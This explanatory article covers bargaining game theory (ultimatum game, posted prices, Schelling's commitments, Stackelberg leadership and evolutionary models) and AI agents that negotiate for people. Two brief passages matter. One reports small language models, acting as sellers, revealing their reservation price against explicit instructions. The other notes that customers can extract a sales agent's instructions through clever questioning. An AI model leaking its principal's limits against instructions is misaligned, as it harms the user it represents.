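# When a Publicly Known Bargaining Policy Helps and When It Hurts

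## What is a publicly known bargaining policy?

A bargaining policy is a rule that fixes what an agent (a person, firm or computer program) will offer, accept or refuse in every situation it may meet. The policy is public when the other party to the bargain, the counterparty, can read or simulate it before making a move. Making a policy public can raise or lower what its owner earns. Game theorists have written about players who bind themselves in advance since the 1930s, and the question now has practical importance because people delegate some bargaining to software.

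Two people have 100 dollars to divide. One, the proposer, proposes a split, which the other, the responder, accepts or rejects. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the responder's rule is "refuse less than 80 dollars". If the proposer knows the rule and knows that she cannot depart from it, the most he can keep is 20 dollars, so he offers her 80. Now suppose her rule is "accept anything". If he knows that, he offers one dollar and she accepts.

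Both results change when the proposer has to guess the responder's policy. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, put the average laboratory offer at about 40 to 50 percent of the sum. If the proposer offers 40 dollars, the demanding responder refuses and earns nothing, while the lenient one accepts and earns 40. Making the policy public therefore raises the demanding responder's earnings from 0 to 80 dollars and lowers the lenient responder's from 40 dollars to 1.

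### The ultimatum game

Economists call this the ultimatum game. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment on it in 1982. In Güth and Kocher's notation, the proposer splits a sum *p* into *x* for himself and *y* for the responder, where *x* + *y* = *p* and neither share is negative. The responder sees the split and chooses δ = 1 (accept) or δ = 0 (reject). The proposer earns δ*x* and the responder δ*y*. Both know the size of the sum and the rules, so the proposer is uncertain only about how the responder will answer.

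Her policy is a list of answers, one for each offer she might get. If 100 dollars are split in whole dollars, the list has 101 entries, and the rules let her fill them in any way she likes. Schuster (2017), in *A New Solution Concept for the Ultimatum Game*, notes that the theory allows responders who accept one offer and reject a larger one. Real people mostly do not behave like that, though experimenters keep finding a few who turn down more than half. If accepting an offer always means accepting every better one, the list reduces to a single number, the acceptance threshold, which is the lowest offer she accepts. It is 80 for the demanding responder above and 0 for the lenient one. Experimenters use this to collect an entire policy in one answer, by asking responders in advance for a minimum acceptable offer. The proposer does not see that answer, so the policy is not public.

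A best response is the policy that earns a player the most against the other player's policy. The best response to "refuse less than 80" is to offer exactly 80. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. "Offer 80" and "refuse less than 80" are a Nash equilibrium, since the proposer would lose his 20 dollars by offering less and the responder cannot get more than 80 from a proposer who offers 80. But "offer 30" and "refuse less than 30" are also a Nash equilibrium. As Güth and Kocher point out, every possible division of the sum is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, so the concept cannot be used to predict who gets what.

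A stricter concept, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, is the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Here the policies must be best responses from every point the game could reach, including points that the players never reach if all goes to plan. Schuster illustrates it with ten euros in whole-euro steps. Say the responder means to reject anything under four euros and the proposer offers one all the same. At that moment rejection costs her a euro and buys her nothing. If she cares only about money she accepts, and a proposer who foresees this has no reason to offer four. The responder ends up with the smallest positive amount at most. ("At most", because an offer of zero leaves her indifferent between her two answers.)

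After a low offer, the responder would do better to drop the 80-dollar rule. A commitment prevents this because it is a policy its owner cannot change after the counterparty has responded to it. One example is a contract that fines the responder 100 dollars for accepting less than 80. The economist Thomas Schelling built his account of bargaining power on such commitments. The standard terms come from Heinrich von Stackelberg, writing in 1934. The player who commits first is the leader, and the player who sees the commitment and then replies is the follower. A responder with a known and binding rule is therefore the leader, even though she moves second in the game itself.

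Commitment value is what an agent gets from its best public commitment, minus what it gets when it cannot commit. If both players care only about money and one dollar is the smallest unit, the responder's best commitment is "refuse less than 99", because the proposer prefers keeping one dollar to getting nothing. Without commitment she gets one dollar, so her commitment value is 98 dollars. Exploitability is what the owner of a fixed policy loses when the counterparty knows the policy instead of guessing it. If a proposer would offer the lenient responder 40 dollars when guessing but only one dollar when he knows her policy, her exploitability is 39 dollars.

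Those figures assume players who care only about money, but laboratory responders behave differently. Güth and Kocher report that acceptance rates fall as offers shrink and approach zero quite quickly below 20 percent of the sum, even though no contract or fine binds responders to refuse. A responder who can count on an offer of 40 without any commitment gains less from making one.

### Posted prices

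A posted price is a price announced to all buyers, who can only take it or leave it. It is an ultimatum, except that the seller doesn't know how much there is to divide. That amount depends on the buyer's valuation, which is what the good is worth to her in money. The seller's equivalent of the valuation is the cost.

The order of moves matters. In *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices* (2014), the seller first sets prices knowing only the distribution from which valuations come. Each buyer then privately learns her own valuation. The buyers arrive one at a time, and each picks what she likes best at those prices from what remains. With a single good, as in *Sequential Posted Price Mechanisms with Correlated Valuations* (2015), a buyer accepts a price *p* exactly when her valuation is at least *p*. For example, a buyer who values a lamp at 70 dollars buys it at 60 dollars but not at 75.

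Suppose three buyers value a lamp at 90, 70 and 40 dollars, the price is 60 dollars, and each lamp costs the seller 20 dollars. The first two buy, but the third doesn't, although she values the lamp at twice what it costs the seller. Consumer surplus, the total of the buyers' valuations minus the prices they pay, is 30 + 10 = 40 dollars, and the seller's profit is 80 dollars.

In this example each buyer's acceptance threshold equals her valuation, but only because the seller has already fixed the price. A buyer who values the lamp at 70 dollars and refuses to buy it at 60 gives up a gain of 10 dollars without changing the price. If her refusals could move the price, she might do better with the rule "never pay more than 50", even though she would still value the lamp at 70. She would give up some purchases worth making, in the hope that a seller who knew the rule would lower the price to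 50 and still make a profit of 30.

### Policy, valuation and talk

A counterparty may learn an agent's policy, its valuation, or only what the agent says about either. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer who hopes to pay 500 dollars for a product but would pay up to 1,000 if necessary. Her AI agent needs to know her limit to decide when to walk away, but if the seller's agent learned it, that agent would know how far it could raise the price without losing the sale.

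In a slightly different case, the product is worth 1,000 dollars to the buyer, but she has bound her agent to refuse any price above 700. A seller who learns only the valuation may ask for 950 and lose the sale. If he learns the policy, he asks for 700. If he hears only the agent's remark that it "really can't go above 500", he learns very little, because the remark is cheap talk, a statement that is free to make, binds nobody and cannot be checked.

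This separation is hard to see in the ultimatum game, because both players value a dollar equally and there is no private valuation to discover. It is easier to see with posted prices, where one kind of knowledge can reveal another. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) uses the example of a seller who posts the profit-maximising price, which depends on the seller's cost and beliefs about buyers. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100 dollars and the cost is *c*, the share of buyers who accept a price *p* is (100 − *p*)/100. The expected profit per buyer is then (*p* − *c*)(100 − *p*)/100, which is largest at *p* = (100 + *c*)/2. A cost of 20 gives a price of 60. A buyer who knows the spread of valuations and assumes that the seller has made this calculation can work back from the price of 60 to the cost of 20, which the seller did not mean to disclose.

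Buyers reveal less under a posted price than in an auction because they only accept or reject the price instead of naming a figure. If a buyer accepts a price of 60, the seller learns only that the buyer's valuation is 60 or more. *Online Posted Pricing with Unknown Time-Discounted Valuations* (2020) lists this as one reason buyers may prefer posted prices, especially if they expect to return to similar markets.

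Negotiators can also reveal their limits in conversation. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers run on small language models such as GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini often disclosed their reservation price, the lowest price they would accept, early in the conversation, although their instructions forbade it. Human negotiators in the same study settled around $230,000, the middle of the range in which both sides gained, while GPT-4.1-mini's deals tended toward the seller's reservation price of $225,000. Disclosing that price leaves a seller little to bargain with, but it may not explain the gap, because the model buyers also routinely opened at $225,000.

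Proving an agent's policy is also different from proving its valuation. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller and a buyer who each delegate to an agent under a machine-enforced mandate, such as a spending cap or a minimum gain. The two agents estimate the good's value from different data. In this model, evidence that the seller's agent received a high estimate can justify a high price, while evidence that it follows a restrained pricing rule shows the buyer that it will not take more than its mandate allows. Proof helps the two sides trade only if it addresses what is in dispute, so a certificate about the estimate does not help a buyer who doubts the rule.

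### Policies meant to be seen

Some owners make their policy public on purpose and choose it with its readers in mind. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose AI manages people's savings and a client who fears that it will steal hers. The company gives her part of the AI's source code so that she can test what it would do before she trusts it with money. Other policies become visible even though their owners chose them without considering how a reader would respond. For example, a customer may extract a sales agent's instructions by clever questioning, or a firm may build its buying agent on a model that anyone can download.

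The two responders described at the start show why the origin of a policy matters. "Accept anything" is a sensible rule for someone who expects no one to read it, because one dollar is better than none. "Refuse less than 80" makes sense only if the proposer reads it first. An agent whose policy was designed to be private and then became public will tend to have lenient rules. The opposite can also happen. A responder might adopt the demanding rule, but if the message never reaches the proposer, who then offers less, both get nothing.

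### Why software makes the question practical

Human bargainers have always had something like policies, but nobody could read them directly, as is sometimes possible with a program. Kovařík and colleagues observe that if an agent's source code is available, another agent can simulate it, either by running a copy or by analysing the code, to learn what it will do. Their paper studies what happens when this simulation costs money. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then bargain with a copy a thousand times and record the prices it accepts.

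Companies and consumers have already begun to delegate bargaining to software. Erdogan and colleagues mention Walmart's automated negotiation with its suppliers. *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a column in The Business Times, describes how Meta's Muse agent found a cheaper internet plan and then offered to phone the provider and ask for the retention team.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the AI company ran in December 2025 for 69 employees of its San Francisco office, each with a budget of 100 dollars. The company's model, Claude, first interviewed participants about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their AI agent to bargain. Their answers went into each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The agents then posted listings, haggled and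 closed deals on the messaging platform Slack, and no human could step in. They struck 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the participants later exchanged the goods in person.

Only the deals in that market counted. Anthropic ran three more in parallel for comparison, and in two of them it assigned some participants Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Across the four markets, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average for the same item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, with a median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did, though the owner's wishes had not changed. An agent's policy therefore includes the model as well as the figures in its prompt, and a counterparty must know both to know the whole policy.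 Every agent in the market that counted ran on Opus, so any of them could in principle have rehearsed against a copy of its opponent's model, but it would have had to guess the other side's prices.

Some agents volunteered such figures. The buyer's agent for that bicycle, which its owner had told to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, said in its first post that it had "up to $100 burnin' a hole in my pocket". Every participant had the same budget, and the post didn't commit the agent to anything. In the 65-dollar sale, the seller's agent opened at 75 dollars, the buyer's agent countered with 55, and they agreed on the midpoint.

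Some participants asked for a tougher policy, instructing their agents to lowball and negotiate hard. Anthropic found that aggressive buyers paid no less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews, and the remainder was not statistically significant. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered for a pilot, so the result may not carry over to a harsher market. The instructions were also private, so an agent on the other side could discover the toughness while haggling but could not read the rule beforehand and adjust its first offer.

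## How can being predictable win a larger share?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a tough instruction does little for a bargainer if the other side cannot see it. He was writing about the part of a negotiation where more for one side means less for the other. Suppose a house is worth 20,000 dollars to the only interested buyer, and the owner would sell for anything above 15,000. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale, so each would give way on the price he was insisting on rather than lose the deal. If both know the range, each also knows that the other would give way, so the range alone does not settle the price.

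Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short retrospective from 1993, he recalled that he first had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he repeatedly saw it in practice. His original essay on the idea became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

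Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* changed what game theorists worked on. In the 1950s they mostly studied how much each group of players could secure by cooperating, and assumed that players could bind themselves. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces the later interest in timing and information largely to Schelling. Reinhard Selten, who devised subgame-perfect equilibrium, and his co-author John Harsanyi credited Schelling with first pointing out how important it is to be able to make firm commitments.

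### How to make a limit true

Schelling's house buyer wants the owner to believe that he will not pay more than 16,000 dollars. The owner knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so the buyer's word is not enough. Schelling advises making the claim true, since true claims are easier to prove than false ones. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, which would reduce the house's worth to him to 16,000 dollars. But he would then gain nothing from buying it at that price.

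A bet works better. The buyer signs an enforceable contract with a third party under which he forfeits 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000 for the house. At 16,000 he gains 4,000. At 16,001 he would gain 3,999 on the house but lose 5,000 on the bet, so he would rather not buy. The owner has seen the contract and knows that the choice is now between selling at 16,000 and not selling.

Schelling pointed out that the owner can try to undo the bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and warning that otherwise he will sell for 16,000 and the bet will pay nothing. A third party who cares about money will take the small sum. Betting with many people makes this harder, because the owner has to find them all and pay them off. Alternatively, the buyer could be an agent whose board has authorised him to spend at most 16,000 and cannot meet again for several months.

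Many of Schelling's other examples come from labour relations and politics. Union officials who want a wage of $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may stir up their members until the members would throw out any negotiator who settled for much less than $2. This weakens the officials' own authority, so management faces a strike that the officials could not call off even if they wanted to. American negotiators can hold a position on tariffs more firmly if Congress has written it into law and will not meet again in time to change it. After an accident, an insurance company's threat to sue is more convincing than the motorist's because the company has a reputation to maintain for future accidents.

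Schelling also doubted that people can commit themselves to just any number. He found it hard to imagine a really firm commitment to a wage of $2.07½, because the other side would ask why it should not be $2.02¼. A round number is easier to defend, and so is a principle, such as a cost-of-living rule that happens to come out at $2.07½. (A contract or a program can hold to an odd figure as easily as to a round one.)

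In all these cases the bargainer leaves the last decision to the other side. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which depends on who could still have prevented an accident. If one driver has sped up so much that he cannot stop, and the other driver sees this, the other driver has to yield. Schelling argues that a bargainer gives up flexibility needlessly if the other side does not know about the limit he has set himself, or does not understand it.

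A bargainer may also commit himself to demanding more than the other side can give. If the buyer has bet that he won't pay more than 16,000 dollars for the house, but the owner needs 17,000, the buyer loses a purchase from which he could have gained up to 3,000.

### The ultimatum game in whole dollars

The responder's threshold in the ultimatum game works the same way. Suppose again that the players split $100 in whole dollars and care only about money.

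Without commitment, the responder gets $0 or $1, depending on whether the proposer expects her to accept an offer of zero. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook chapter, calls the $1 outcome efficient but unfair.

Now suppose she fixes a threshold *t* that she cannot change, and he sees it before he makes his offer. If he offers less than *t*, he earns nothing. If he offers *t* or more, he keeps the rest of the $100, so for any threshold from 1 to 99 his best response is to offer exactly *t*. Her earnings rise dollar for dollar with the threshold, up to 99, where he still keeps a dollar.

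She never has to refuse anything. Schelling noted that, in general, the more certain someone is to carry out a threat, the less likely they are to have to.

A threshold of 100 is riskier than 99. The proposer earns nothing whatever he offers, so all 101 possible offers are best responses. If he offers the full 100, she gets one dollar more than she would with a threshold of 99. If he offers less, she gets nothing instead of 99 dollars. The higher threshold is therefore worth choosing only if she is more than 99 percent sure that he will offer the full 100. Schelling allows that the owner of the house might be angry enough to withhold it "in sheer spite". In this game, refusing to meet her threshold out of spite costs the proposer a dollar if the threshold is 99 and nothing if it is 100.

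"Offer 99" and "refuse less than 99" form one of this game's many Nash equilibria even without commitment. Commitment lets the responder choose which equilibrium the players reach.

### Committing to a move that is not a best response

In other games, a commitment leads to an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the original game. Stackelberg studied a market in which two firms decide how much to produce. Suppose the price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 40 units, the price is 40 dollars, and each earns 1,600 dollars. If one firm commits first and the other sees its decision, the leader produces 60 units. The follower's best response is to produce 30, so the price drops to 30 dollars, and the leader earns 1,800 dollars while the follower earns 900.

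Once the follower has settled on 30 units, the leader would like to cut back to 45, which would raise the price to 45 dollars and its earnings to 2,025 dollars. But if the leader could do that, the follower would have no reason to limit itself to 30, so the leader earns its extra 200 dollars only because it cannot change its quantity afterward.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the advantage with a game small enough to solve by hand. The leader chooses up or down, and the follower chooses left or right. Each pair lists the leader's payoff first.

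| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays up, which earns her one more than down whatever the follower does. He expects this and plays left, so each gets 1. If she can commit to down, he plays right and she gets 2. Just announcing down would not help her, because he knows she would still gain by switching to up.

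She can do better still with a mixed strategy, a rule that picks between moves at random with fixed probabilities. Let *q* be the probability that she plays up. The follower then expects *q* from left and 1 − *q* from right, so he plays right as long as *q* is below one half. Her expected payoff is 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*, so *q* = 0.499 gives her 2.499. An even mix makes the follower indifferent, and she gets 2.5 if he plays right but 0.5 if he plays left.

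The follower pays for her improvement. He gets 1 when she commits to down, but only 0.5 against the even mix.

This works only if the follower sees the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the leader tossed a coin and showed him the result before he moved, he would play left against up and right against down, and she would average 1.5. Conitzer points out that a leader never gains by randomising over which move to reveal, since she could commit to the best of those moves instead.

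### The general result

In a two-player game with finitely many moves, optimal commitment never leaves the leader worse off, in a sense that von Stengel and Zamir made precise in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010). The leader commits to a mixed strategy, and the other player always chooses a best response. Taken as a set, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as her payoffs in both the Nash and the correlated equilibria of the game with simultaneous moves. In a correlated equilibrium, the players act on signals from a shared random source, as drivers do at a traffic light.

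The words "as a set" are needed because of ties. When the follower is indifferent, the leader's payoff depends on his choice, so there may be several equilibrium payoffs. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), these payoffs form an interval. The bottom is at least as high as her lowest Nash payoff, and the top is at least as high as her highest. In the ultimatum game, the responder's payoff as leader lies between 99 and 100, while her Nash payoffs range from 0 to 100. The theorem does not guarantee that she does as well as in every Nash equilibrium. In one of them, the proposer offers all 100 because she refuses anything less, but as leader she may get only 99.

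Conitzer sketches why the result holds for Nash equilibria. Suppose the leader commits to the strategy she plays in any given Nash equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy may mix several moves, but each must be a best response to hers, or he would not use it. Her equilibrium payoff is a weighted average of her payoffs against these moves, so at least one of them gives her that average or more. If the follower picks that move, she does at least as well as in the equilibrium, and some other commitment may be better still.

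This argument doesn't guarantee that the follower will pick the move the leader prefers, but she can usually make that move his only best response by shifting her probabilities slightly. In Conitzer's game, for example, the leader plays up with probability 0.499 instead of 0.5. She can make the resulting loss as small as she likes.

This doesn't work with a threshold of 100. Whatever the responder's policy, a proposer who offers 100 keeps nothing, and he can't do worse by offering 99. No small change in her policy will make him strictly prefer to offer 100, so she has to leave him at least a dollar.

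### Why the leader may need to randomise

The proof also assumes that the leader can commit to whatever she plays in equilibrium, which may be a random strategy. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the leader wins a dollar if the sides match and loses a dollar if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time, and the leader breaks even on average.

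If she can commit only to always showing heads or always showing tails, the follower shows the other side and she loses a dollar each round. If she can commit to an even mix, she breaks even on average whatever he does. With an uneven mix, her average loss is between zero and a dollar. For example, if she shows heads 60 percent of the time, he always shows tails, and she loses an average of 20 cents a round.

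In matching pennies, no commitment earns a player more than zero. More generally, in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, committing to the best mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts, which follows from the minimax theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Bargaining is different because both sides lose if they fail to agree. The responder with a threshold of 99 can win a larger share because the proposer wants to avoid that loss.

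Randomising matters outside such games too. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* contains a proof that, if a game has finitely many moves and no awkward ties, a best commitment that involves no randomising is already part of a Nash equilibrium. A leader who wants more than any Nash equilibrium gives her must therefore mix if she is to commit optimally. Conitzer's leader gets 2 by committing to down, which beats the equilibrium, but she needs the mix to get close to 2.5. (Stackelberg's firms fall outside this result because they choose from a continuous range of quantities.)

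The leader's gain need not come at the follower's expense. In the usual version of the traveller's dilemma, which the same paper discusses, two travellers have lost identical suitcases and an airline asks each to claim between 2 and 100 dollars. It pays both the lower claim, plus 2 dollars for the one who claimed less and minus 2 for the one who claimed more. Each wants to undercut the other by a dollar, so in the only Nash equilibrium both claim 2. But if one traveller visibly commits to claiming 100, the other does best by claiming 99. The follower then gets 101 dollars and the leader 97. The paper's optimal commitment, which is mixed, comes very close to the best joint outcome and pays both travellers the same.

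### What the theorem assumes

The follower has to see the commitment before he replies, and a noisy or costly view of it can weaken the leader's position.

The commitment must also be what Conitzer calls absolute, meaning the leader cannot backtrack. The firm that produces 60 units and the player who commits to down would both like to change their choices afterwards, and a follower who thinks they can will not respond as they hope.

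The follower also has to maximise his own payoff, and the leader has to know what that payoff is. A proposer who finds a demand for 99 dollars insulting can refuse it at a cost of one dollar, and real people sometimes do. The house buyer who bets on 16,000 when the owner needs 17,000 fails because he has misjudged the owner, even though the owner behaves rationally.

A bargainer can gain by leading only if the other side has not also committed itself. If two bargainers have each bound themselves to take at least 60 of the 100 dollars, no division satisfies both. In Schelling's example, people bargain by post and their offers bind them as soon as they sign, so two incompatible commitments can cross in the mail. The theorem also covers only two players. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more, a limit they had already reported in *Leadership with commitment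 to mixed strategies* (2004).

Finally, the theorem is about the best commitment a leader could make, which may not be the policy an agent actually has. If the leader in Conitzer's game commits to playing up with probability 0.4, she gets 2.4. If she commits to 0.6, the follower switches to left and she gets 0.6, less than the 1 she would get without committing. Her rule is equally visible and binding in both cases, and the follower is equally rational. Likewise, in the ultimatum game, a commitment to accept anything can be as firm as a commitment to refuse less than 99.

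## When does a known policy get exploited?

Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem does not cover an agent whose policy differs from its best commitment. Whether that agent gains or loses when the counterparty reads its policy depends on what the counterparty would have done without reading it.

### A test for thresholds

Suppose a responder in the 100-dollar ultimatum game has a fixed threshold *t*, which the proposer cannot see. The proposer believes that thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so he expects an offer of *x* to succeed with probability *x*/100. If it does, he keeps 100 − *x*. His average earnings are therefore *x*(100 − *x*)/100, which comes to 21 dollars for an offer of 30 or 70 and 25 dollars for an offer of 50, his best offer.

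The table shows what four responders earn from this proposer.

| Threshold | Earnings if secret | Earnings if public | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 20 | −30 |
| 49 | 50 | 49 | −1 |
| 51 | 0 | 51 | +51 |
| 80 | 0 | 80 | +80 |

Let *g* be the offer an uninformed proposer makes, and let *t* be the responder's threshold, the lowest offer she will accept. If *t* is at most *g*, she gets *g* when her threshold is secret and *t* when it is public, so she loses *g* − *t* from publicity. If *t* is greater than *g*, she refuses the offer and gets nothing when her threshold is secret, but gets *t* when it is public. Publicity therefore helps her exactly when *t* is greater than *g*. Its effect on her payoff jumps at *g* because a responder whose threshold is just above *g* gains a whole deal that would otherwise have failed.

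Publishing the same threshold can help or hurt a responder, depending on how it compares with the thresholds the proposer expects. A responder with a threshold of 30 dollars loses 20 dollars by publishing it to the proposer above. But if that proposer believed that thresholds ranged evenly from 0 to 20 dollars, he would offer 20, she would refuse, and publishing would gain her 30 dollars. Since laboratory proposers offer 40 to 50 percent on average, a responder who would accept 20 percent usually does better if they don't know it.

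If the first proposer's beliefs are correct and every threshold becomes public, the more lenient half of responders get an average of 25 dollars instead of 50, while the tougher half get an average of 75 instead of nothing. The average across all responders rises from 25 dollars to 50. The average for proposers also rises from 25 to 50, because no deal fails any more. These results hold only as long as the thresholds stay the same.

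### What silence reveals

If responders can choose whether to prove their thresholds, one with a threshold of 80 will prove it and one with a threshold of 20 will stay silent. The proposer can then infer that a silent responder probably has a low threshold, which seems to be a reason to offer her less.

In the example it isn't. Suppose everyone with a threshold above 50 discloses it. The remaining thresholds range evenly from 0 to 50, so an offer of *x* in that range succeeds with probability *x*/50 and earns the proposer *x*(100 − *x*)/50 on average. An offer of 40 earns 48 dollars on average, while an offer of 50 earns 50 dollars because every silent responder accepts it. The proposer has no reason to offer more, so silent responders still get 50 dollars.

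This does not depend on the thresholds being evenly spread. Responders with thresholds above *g* would have refused every offer up to *g*. Removing them from the silent group multiplies each of those offers' chance of acceptance by the same factor, so the best of them is still *g*. Offers above *g* are now no more likely to be accepted than *g* itself.

Responders who stay silent start to lose money when less demanding responders disclose as well. Suppose that of 100 responders, 50 have a threshold of 20 dollars, 40 have a threshold of 50, and 10 have a threshold of 80. The proposer earns 40 dollars on average by offering 20, 45 by offering 50, and 20 by offering 80, so he offers 50. If only the ten toughest disclose, he still offers the others 50.

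The forty responders with a threshold of 50 dollars now get 50 dollars whether or not they disclose it. But if they worry even slightly that the proposer might offer 49, which they would refuse, they have a reason to disclose. Once they do, only the fifty lenient responders have not disclosed, and the proposer offers them 20 dollars, so each loses 30 dollars without having revealed anything.

Expectations alone can produce a similar result when thresholds are evenly spread. If everyone with a threshold above 30 discloses, the proposer's best offer to the rest is 30. A responder with a threshold of 40 would refuse that offer, so she is right to disclose. A lenient responder can therefore count on an offer of 50 only if enough tougher responders also stay silent.

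### A public concession schedule

An acceptance threshold can also change over time. Suppose a seller asks 80 dollars for a good, lowers the price by 5 dollars each round, and stops at 20. A buyer values the good at 100. If she thinks 80 is the final price, she buys immediately and gains 20. If she has read the schedule, she knows she could gain 80 by waiting twelve rounds.

Whether she waits depends on her discount factor *d*, which is what a dollar gained one round later is worth to her now. Buying after *n* rounds is worth (20 + 5*n*)*d*ⁿ.

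| Rounds waited | Price | Value if *d* = 0.99 | Value if *d* = 0.9 | Value if *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 75 | 24.8 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 70 | 29.4 | 24.3 | 19.2 |
| 6 | 50 | 47.1 | 26.6 | 13.1 |
| 12 | 20 | 70.9 | 22.6 | 5.5 |

The buyer with a discount factor of 0.99 waits all twelve rounds and pays 20 dollars. The seller loses 60 dollars by letting her see the schedule, plus whatever he loses from the delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, the buyer does best to wait five or six rounds. At 0.8, waiting one round makes no difference to her, and waiting longer makes her worse off.

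A patient buyer who knows the seller's price schedule can wait for the lowest price on it, so the seller gets little more than that price even if the opening price is high. A pricing algorithm that learns to cut its price after every refusal has the same weakness.

Smaller price cuts would protect the seller. Buying now is worth 20 dollars to the most patient of these buyers, and waiting one round for a price cut of *c* dollars is worth 0.99(20 + *c*). Waiting is better for her only if *c* is above about 20 cents, so he could publish a schedule that falls by 20 cents a round and she would still buy at once. Competition among buyers also helps him. If there is a 20 percent chance each round that someone else takes the good, even she has no reason to wait for the 5-dollar cuts.

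### When interests are strictly opposed

A commitment can help in a bargain because the follower's best response may also be good for the leader. It can't help in matching pennies, where the follower's best response is always the worst one for the leader. Playing heads and tails with equal probability protects the leader, but it would protect her equally well if the follower didn't know she was doing it.

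The even mix is safe to publish only if the individual draws are unpredictable. A computer program may generate its "random" choices from a starting number. If the follower finds out that number and how the program uses it, he can predict every choice and win a dollar each round. If he predicts correctly only 60 percent of the time, she still loses an average of 20 cents a round.

Predictability can instead help both sides of a bargain. Suppose two people are splitting 100 dollars, and the responder tosses a coin to decide whether the least she will accept is 20 or 80. If the proposer knows this but can't see the coin, an offer of 20 earns him 40 dollars on average and an offer of 80 earns him 20. He offers 20, she refuses half the time, and she averages 10 dollars. If he can predict the toss, he always offers exactly her minimum, and she averages 50. His average also rises, from 40 dollars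 to 50, because they always agree.

### How exploitation breeds tougher policies

Thresholds can also change as people copy whoever is doing well. In evolutionary models, policies that earn more become more common through inheritance or imitation, without anyone having to work out a best response.

Which thresholds spread depends on whether proposers can see them. If proposers have to guess and offer 50, responders with a threshold of 20 earn more than those with a threshold of 80, so the tougher policy dies out. If proposers can see thresholds and exploit the lenient responders, the tough ones earn more and replace them.

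Poulsen (2007), in *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game*, studied this process in a population where proposers can base their offers on what they know about responders' thresholds. The responders' share grows as proposers become more likely to receive correct information and pay less for it. Van Schoor (2025), in *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game*, explains that Poulsen used two models. In one, proposers learn a responder's threshold with a fixed probability. In the other, they can buy the information for a fixed fee, and do so if the fee is low enough.

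Poulsen concludes that reliable, cheap information benefits an individual proposer but hurts proposers as a group in the long run. With the evenly spread thresholds above, a proposer who can read them earns 50 dollars on average, compared with 25 by guessing. But if every proposer reads them, the responders with the highest thresholds earn the most, and others copy them. Once the average threshold rises above 75, proposers earn less than they did by guessing.

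Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, reduced the game to two possible offers, one high and one low, both less than half the sum. Each player is equally likely to be proposer or responder. Three kinds of player matter:

- "reasonable" players offer little and accept anything
- "fair" players offer the high amount and refuse the low one
- a mixed type offers the high amount but would accept the low one

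When proposers have no information about responders, reasonable players eventually take over. While everyone makes high offers, the fair and mixed types earn the same because there are no low offers for the fair type to refuse, so the mixed type can become common by chance. Reasonable players then spread by making low offers to the mixed type, which accepts them.

Suppose players sometimes learn who would accept a low offer, and those who usually make high offers give such responders slightly less on average. If the high offer is 40 dollars and the average reduction is 5, the mixed type receives an average of 35 dollars from players who make high offers, while the fair type receives 40. The fair type does better however small the reduction. This prevents the reasonable players from taking over the way they did before, although they can still win if they are common enough at the start. With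 these figures, they need to make up more than 65 percent of a population that contains only fair and reasonable players.

With full information, generous proposers make low offers to responders who would accept them. In a population of lenient responders, they earn as much as proposers who always offer little, so they can become common by chance. Once there are enough generous proposers, responders who refuse low offers do better than those who accept them, and the fair type takes over.

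Nowak and colleagues also simulated 100 players who could choose any offer and any threshold. A fraction of the players heard about each accepted deal. Proposers made their usual offer unless they knew that the responder had accepted less, in which case they offered that amount. Occasionally they tried a slightly lower offer. When nobody heard about past deals, offers and thresholds fell close to zero. As the fraction rose, both moved toward half the sum, with thresholds slightly below offers.

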